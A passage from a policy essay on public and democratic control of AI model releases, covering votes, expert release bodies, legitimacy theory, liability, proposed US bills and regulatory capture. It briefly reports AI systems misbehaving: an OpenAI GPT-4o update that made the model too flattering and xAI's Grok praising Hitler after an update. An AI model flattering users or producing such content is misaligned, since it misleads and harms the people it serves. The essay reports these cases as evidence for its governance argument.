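Verifying training is much further off, because training uses vastly more computation and data than producing an answer. In principle, a developer could forfeit a deposit if it failed to prove that it had trained a model as voters decided, but Allen and colleagues conclude that existing methods fall far short of what the most advanced models would require. For now, a more realistic check is an auditor with access to the servers, who could compare hashes at unannounced times. A contract or law could penalize a mismatch,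 and the penalty would have to exceed what the developer stood to gain by ignoring the vote.

### Which updates could go to a vote?

Allen and colleagues think some decisions in AI development suit community control better than others. They see little use for it in low-level design choices, and think that the data for a model's initial training is too vast for meaningful public input. Later training, where developers shape a model's values, is more promising. They put the choice of safety tests and release thresholds in between, because it mixes technical judgement with views about acceptable risk. Combining their division with the limits on time and proof gives a rough order:

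| Update or rule | Role for voters | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broad principles in the behaviour document | Decide in advance | They turn on values, and everyone can read the text |
| Retirement policy, such as notice periods | Decide in advance | Users know what losing a model would cost them |
| Required tests and release thresholds | Decide in advance, from options that experts draft | Voters can choose how much risk to accept |
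| New weights and further training | Review afterwards | Releases are too frequent and the evidence too technical |
| Routine system prompt changes | Review in batches | There may be many, and most are minor |
| Urgent fixes and withdrawals of dangerous models | Never delay; review afterwards | Waiting leaves people exposed to harm |

Reviewing a model after release is weaker than approving it beforehand, but it would have some force if voters could order a withdrawal or tighten the rules for the next model. They would also have evidence from real use, which no voter has before a release.

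The best reply to the objections about speed and expertise is to have voters set the rules and leave each release to an expert body. Legislatures and medicines regulators already divide work in much this way. This arrangement fits the timetable, since METR had its findings on Mythos 5.2 well before the launch. The expert body's members could also see confidential results that would be dangerous to publish. Optimism tried something similar with its elected technical board, but the foundation behind the network later persuaded token holders to dissolve the board.

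An expert body also has fewer members to capture than an electorate. A developer could capture it without bribery by controlling its members' access to the model or editing what they publish. METR worked on Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement and drafted its own summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. A body that decided on releases would need guaranteed access, its own budget and the right to publish its verdict without the developer's consent.

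Arbitrum's constitution also recommends that no organisation hold more than three of the Security Council's 12 seats, one fewer than it takes to block an action. Token holders can dismiss a member between elections if five-sixths of the votes cast favour removal and at least 10% of votable tokens are cast in favour or abstain. On a body for AI releases, a threshold this high would protect members who made an unpopular but correct decision, but it would also make a captured member hard to remove.

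Voters would also need control over changes to the thresholds. Anthropic's August risk report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There may have been good technical reasons for both changes. But if a developer can redefine the level of risk that stops a release, it can get a model past an honest expert body without persuading any voters.

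## Would approval by vote be legitimate?

A vote can be free from capture and still give a developer no right to release a model. Suppose 10,000 shareholders, none of them dominant, read the test results and vote honestly for a model that will earn them money and make other people's computers easier to hack. Nobody has captured the vote, but the people at risk had no say in it. In this section, "stakeholders" means everyone a model update may affect, including people who never use the model.

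### Participation, procedure and results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people taking part in decisions and from leaders responding to the public. Output legitimacy comes from policies that work and serve the common good. *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on how well decision-makers follow a fair procedure. This includes being competent, accountable and open, and listening to those with an interest in the matter.

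Schmidt argues that strong input can partly make up for weak output, and vice versa. Voters may put up with a poor policy they chose, or accept a central bank they never elected if it keeps prices stable. A clean procedure cannot make up for a lack of input or output, but corruption can damage both. In 1999 the European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal overshadowed the Commission's work on enlarging the EU and helped critics who called the EU undemocratic.

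Preventing capture protects the procedure, but it doesn't ensure that people take part or that the results are good. Few users took part in Facebook's 2012 votes, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update made the model too flattering, although nobody is known to have rigged the votes or the user ratings.

Schmidt also assumes that the EU has already gained some acceptance as an authority, and asks only whether it governs legitimately. An AI developer can't make that assumption about its voters, and would have to show that they were entitled to decide the question at all.

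### Who should have a vote?

The usual starting point is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to Roman law and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. A narrower alternative, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to the people a rule binds. For example, a national fishing quota binds that country's boats but also affects foreign boats in the same waters. A chatbot's terms of service bind its users, but a job applicant rejected by an employer's model is affected without having agreed to any terms.

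*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) identifies a logical problem in the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. Suppose a developer holds a vote on whether to add Swahili to its model. If the vote passes, Swahili speakers are affected and should have been included. If it fails, nothing changes for them and they had no claim to vote. The developer would therefore need to know the result before it could decide who was entitled to vote.

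Goodin proposes including everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. But voters could also put other questions on the agenda, and someone somewhere has an interest in each of those. The principle would therefore give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Goodin accepts this as the ideal, admits that it is impossible, and suggests international law under which people could claim compensation for decisions made elsewhere.

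In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin adds that voting by territory once made sense because people mostly affected their neighbours. That is not true of a frontier model, which may affect a call-centre worker in Manila more than someone living beside the developer's office. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but objects that it leaves the principle unable to draw the boundaries of an electorate, which was its original purpose.

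Even ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were only about a tenth of the world's population. Suppose an update would earn the model's owners $100 million, be worth 50 cents to each of 800 million users, and cost each of the other 7.4 billion people 10 cents through extra fraud. The owners and users would both approve it. A vote of everyone would reject it by about nine to one, which is the right result because the update would do $740 million of harm and $500 million of good.

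If the fraud cost each non-user only one cent, the harm would fall to $74 million, but people voting in their own interest would still reject the update by nine to one. Weighting votes by stakes would correct this. Tännsjö observes in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* that proportional influence fits best if democracy is a way of adding up interests. But someone would have to measure those interests, and whoever did could decide the result.

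| Basis of the vote | What it can justify | What it cannot justify |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Decisions about the owners' money, such as a merger | Risks to people who own nothing |
| Use | Terms of the service, such as notice before a model's retirement | Harm to people who never use it |
| Personhood | Limits on risks that everyone shares | Overriding private choices that harm nobody else |

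Ownership is the weakest basis for a vote on safety, because paying for a share or token does not show that the decision will affect the owner more than others. One vote per person is the strongest basis, but no list of the world's people exists, so any real vote would cover only a sample or a single country.

People can have influence without a vote, though. Fung and Gray point out that those affected by a decision can also have a right to speak, or decision-makers can have a duty to examine how it affects those people. Both are weaker than voting but much easier to extend to billions of people.

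### The case for giving the public power

In *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One* (2026), which holds up a DAO as an example, the former Arbitrum executive's central claim is that a developer's rules, however wise, lack authority if no outsider helped write them and no agreed procedure exists for amending them. The executive argues that people can improve a bad rule from a legitimate process, but will resist or evade a good rule from a bad process.

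The essay's main example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which praised Hitler in July 2025 after an update. Musk controlled the company, the training and the platform, and needed nobody's permission. As a remedy, the executive proposes that an independent institution convene a body of ordinary people to settle foundational questions, such as what counts as harm. Developers could still handle routine matters.

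The essay goes too far in saying that AI companies don't use such methods, since Anthropic and OpenAI have each adopted a little of what the public suggested, though neither had to. The executive's experience also shows that a procedure isn't enough. Only about 10% took part at Arbitrum, and the executive thinks most of the others stayed away because they rightly expected to be ignored.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for how much power an organisation has handed over.

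| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the developer decides |
| 1 | Gives advice, which the developer can interpret as it likes |
| 2 | Writes complete rules, which take effect unless the developer amends or vetoes them under a procedure it fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes decisions that the developer cannot veto |
| 4 | Makes such decisions automatically whenever a set condition is met, such as the launch of a new model |
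| 5 | Also decides when and how to use public processes |

Anthropic's public constitution was roughly a move from level 0 to level 1. Facebook promised its users level 3 if turnout was high enough, but no vote met that condition. Optimism's groups had a binding veto, but the foundation kept the power to suspend three of them, so it never handed over level 5. A developer could similarly advertise a binding vote and still control whether the next one takes place.

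A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a developer could bind itself to a poor decision if participants are uninformed or easy to manipulate. They see a stronger moral case for sharing power when a decision affects third parties who can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. Releasing a model that could help hackers would meet these conditions, but changing a chatbot's tone usually would not.

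The scale measures how much power moves, but not whether the people who receive it have a right to it. Meta created its Oversight Board to review decisions about posts on its platforms. The board reaches level 4 on individual posts, although it was not designed to represent the public. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes vetoes for stakeholder groups over high-risk AI, but acknowledges that it has no clear method for choosing legitimate representatives of affected communities.

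### The case against more participation

*Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich, 2022) argues that AI doesn't need new forms of public participation, because existing institutions already govern much of what AI does and new processes would duplicate them. Participation also takes a lot of time and money, which Himmelreich thinks leads to injustice. For example, a parent with two jobs can't attend every meeting, but a company can pay someone to do so. Himmelreich would instead make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

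The objection about the time required applies much more to mass votes than to small panels. If 200,000 people each spent 60 hours a year studying one developer's models, that would take 12 million hours. A panel of 99 people meeting for five weekends would take about 8,000 hours. Choosing members by lot and paying them would also reduce the advantage of people with time to spare.

Relying on existing governments has its own problems. Ovadya and colleagues reply that governments often act more slowly than developers, know less about the models, and have no authority over people or companies abroad. Some are also undemocratic. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* (2023) adds that AI influences democratic processes, so elected institutions are not independent of the technology they would control. For instance, a model that slightly favoured one party could affect which officials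 are elected to regulate it.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight sceptical arguments as mistaken, though they accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks. Given Himmelreich's argument, anyone proposing a stakeholder vote should still explain why it would work better than improving a public agency.

Others would leave most decisions to developers. In *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, McGarry (2026), who writes for the free-market Taxpayers Protection Alliance, argues that a government's decisions are those of a temporary coalition, not of "the people", and that private companies are a useful counterweight to the state. McGarry cites the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company objected to the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.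 If developers had to do whatever elected officials wanted, no developer could have raised that objection.

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley worries more about majorities than about officials. In a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, a vote on every new building might prevent anyone from ever building a mosque. Voting on a model's values could likewise impose the majority's opinions on everyone who uses it. Masley notes that more Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, and is glad that the leading models don't reflect this view.

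This is a good reason to let users choose between models, or adjust one to their own values, when their choice affects only themselves. It doesn't justify letting a developer endanger others, and Masley accepts that the public should control risks on the scale of powerful new weapons.

The usual answer to such risks is liability, which lets developers decide but makes them pay for the harm they cause. It works well when a court can identify the harm and the developer can afford to pay. Suppose a release would earn a developer $1 billion but has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the developer should not go ahead. But if the developer has only $500 billion to lose, its expected payout is $500 million, so the release is still profitable.

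Compulsory insurance would reduce this gap, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion either, so liability suits ordinary harms better than catastrophes. It can also work alongside public participation. Siddarth's *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI* includes clearer liability in an agenda that tries to combine participation, safety and progress.

### May a majority impose a risk on others?

Fung and Gray discuss Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries benefit and others suffer worse storms. Fung and Gray ask whether people abroad should have a say even if Americans benefited overall and fully supported the project. A national vote to release a dangerous model would raise the same problem, since a criminal could use the model against people in any country.

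Requiring everyone's consent would not work, because one person could block any update, including a safety fix. Democracies also impose risks on people who voted against taking them, for example by licensing a power station. Imposing such a risk is easier to defend when those people share in the benefits, can campaign to reverse the decision, and can claim compensation if something goes wrong. A catastrophe can remove all three conditions, and people in other countries may lack them from the start.

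Suppose a model would save 500 lives a year through better medicine, but might help someone start an epidemic that kills ten million people. If the chance of such an epidemic is one in 100,000 a year, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, and the model saves lives overall. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected toll is 1,000, and the model costs more lives than it saves. Safety tests cannot measure chances this small, so a majority that approved the model would be risking other people's lives without knowing whether it saves lives overall. A majority has a reasonable claim to accept modest, reversible risks that it shares, but a much weaker claim to accept irreversible risks for outsiders.

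That is a reason to put a few limits beyond the reach of an ordinary vote, as constitutions do with basic rights. These could include a ban on helping to make weapons that could kill thousands and a requirement that people can always shut the model down. The rules for changing those limits need the same protection, as the attack on Term Finance showed.

Somebody still has to write the limits, and they may write them badly. A broad ban on work with dangerous viruses could stop a model from helping to develop vaccines. One solution is to make limits easier to tighten than to loosen. A simple majority could add a restriction for a year, while removing a permanent one would take two-thirds of voters and the agreement of an independent safety body. But a competitor could use temporary restrictions to hold back a rival's model, so each one would need a published reason and a right of appeal.

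### What Congress could do instead

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for binding safety standards set by the government rather than companies. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would partly meet this request, but none has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

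| Bill | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| FRONTIER Act | It sets no binding federal safety standards |

The power to block a model means little if the regulator can't evaluate models in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which a federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), must evaluate models before release. CAISI cannot block a model, and the developer can release it if CAISI misses a deadline. If CAISI could complete 20 evaluations a year and developers submitted 60 models, 40 would reach the public without a finished evaluation.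 Under a rule like the MONITOR Act's, those 40 would have to wait, which is safer but would put the regulator under great pressure to hurry.

A regulator would have a better claim to authority than a developer's own ballot, because voters can replace the politicians who oversee the regulator and courts can review its decisions. But Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, and Congress can give everyone else some protection but not a vote.

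### A public council

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, selected at random for two-year terms. After three months of training, they would choose three constitutions for AI models from drafts by developers, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Only developers seeking federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three.

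Choosing three constitutions allows for the differences in values that concern Masley. The proposal also gives the public real influence without requiring millions of people to read test reports. Frazier expects few developers to turn down federal money and thinks other large customers would come to prefer models that met the same standard.

But the council would control only the document, and a model can depart from its constitution. CAISI would help prepare the training, analyse the drafts and recall the council when models changed, which would give its staff a great deal of influence. Developers could submit several similar drafts to narrow the choice. An outsider could try to buy a place on the list, which would cost $1 million at $10 a signature, although the council could still reject the draft.

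Frazier points to AI tools that help large groups find common ground. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports this use but concludes that the evidence so far shows only that parts of the process can work in carefully designed settings, not that they work reliably in general use.

### Regulators can be captured too

Regulatory capture happens when an agency serves the industry it oversees, or another narrow interest, instead of the public. It rarely requires bribery. Officials may depend on companies for data, hope to work for them later, or hear from their lobbyists every week but almost never from ordinary people. Olson's argument about small groups also applies here.

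Companies can start influencing regulation before the agency exists. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Lobbying for a weak bill isn't capture unless lawmakers adopt it and the public is worse off as a result, and two stronger bills appeared within weeks. But few members of the public could have drafted a federal bill and gotten it to Congress.

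| Route | Who has a say | Likely means of capture | Ways to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote run by the developer | Whoever the developer enrols | Buying votes, or changing who qualifies | The developer's own rules |
| Federal regulator | American voters, through elected politicians | Lobbying, future jobs, reliance on company data, political pressure | Elections, courts and new laws |
| Public council | A random sample of Americans | Control of the training and the list of drafts | New members every two years, or new laws |
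| Developer with liability | Owners and managers, then courts | Lobbying for limits on damages | Lawsuits and new laws |

Capturing a regulator could do more damage than capturing one developer's vote, because the regulator's decisions cover the whole industry. Regulatory capture is also harder to notice than a sudden purchase of tokens. But bribing an official is a crime, while buying votes in a DAO often breaks no rule. A regulator's order also has legal force that a developer's private ballot lacks.

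The president is as likely a source of capture as the companies. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, and the Commerce Department, which would house the new regulator, has already used export controls against Anthropic. A president could use the same power to punish a critic or favour a friend. Fixed terms for the regulator's leaders, published reasons for each decision and a quick appeal to a court would make that harder.
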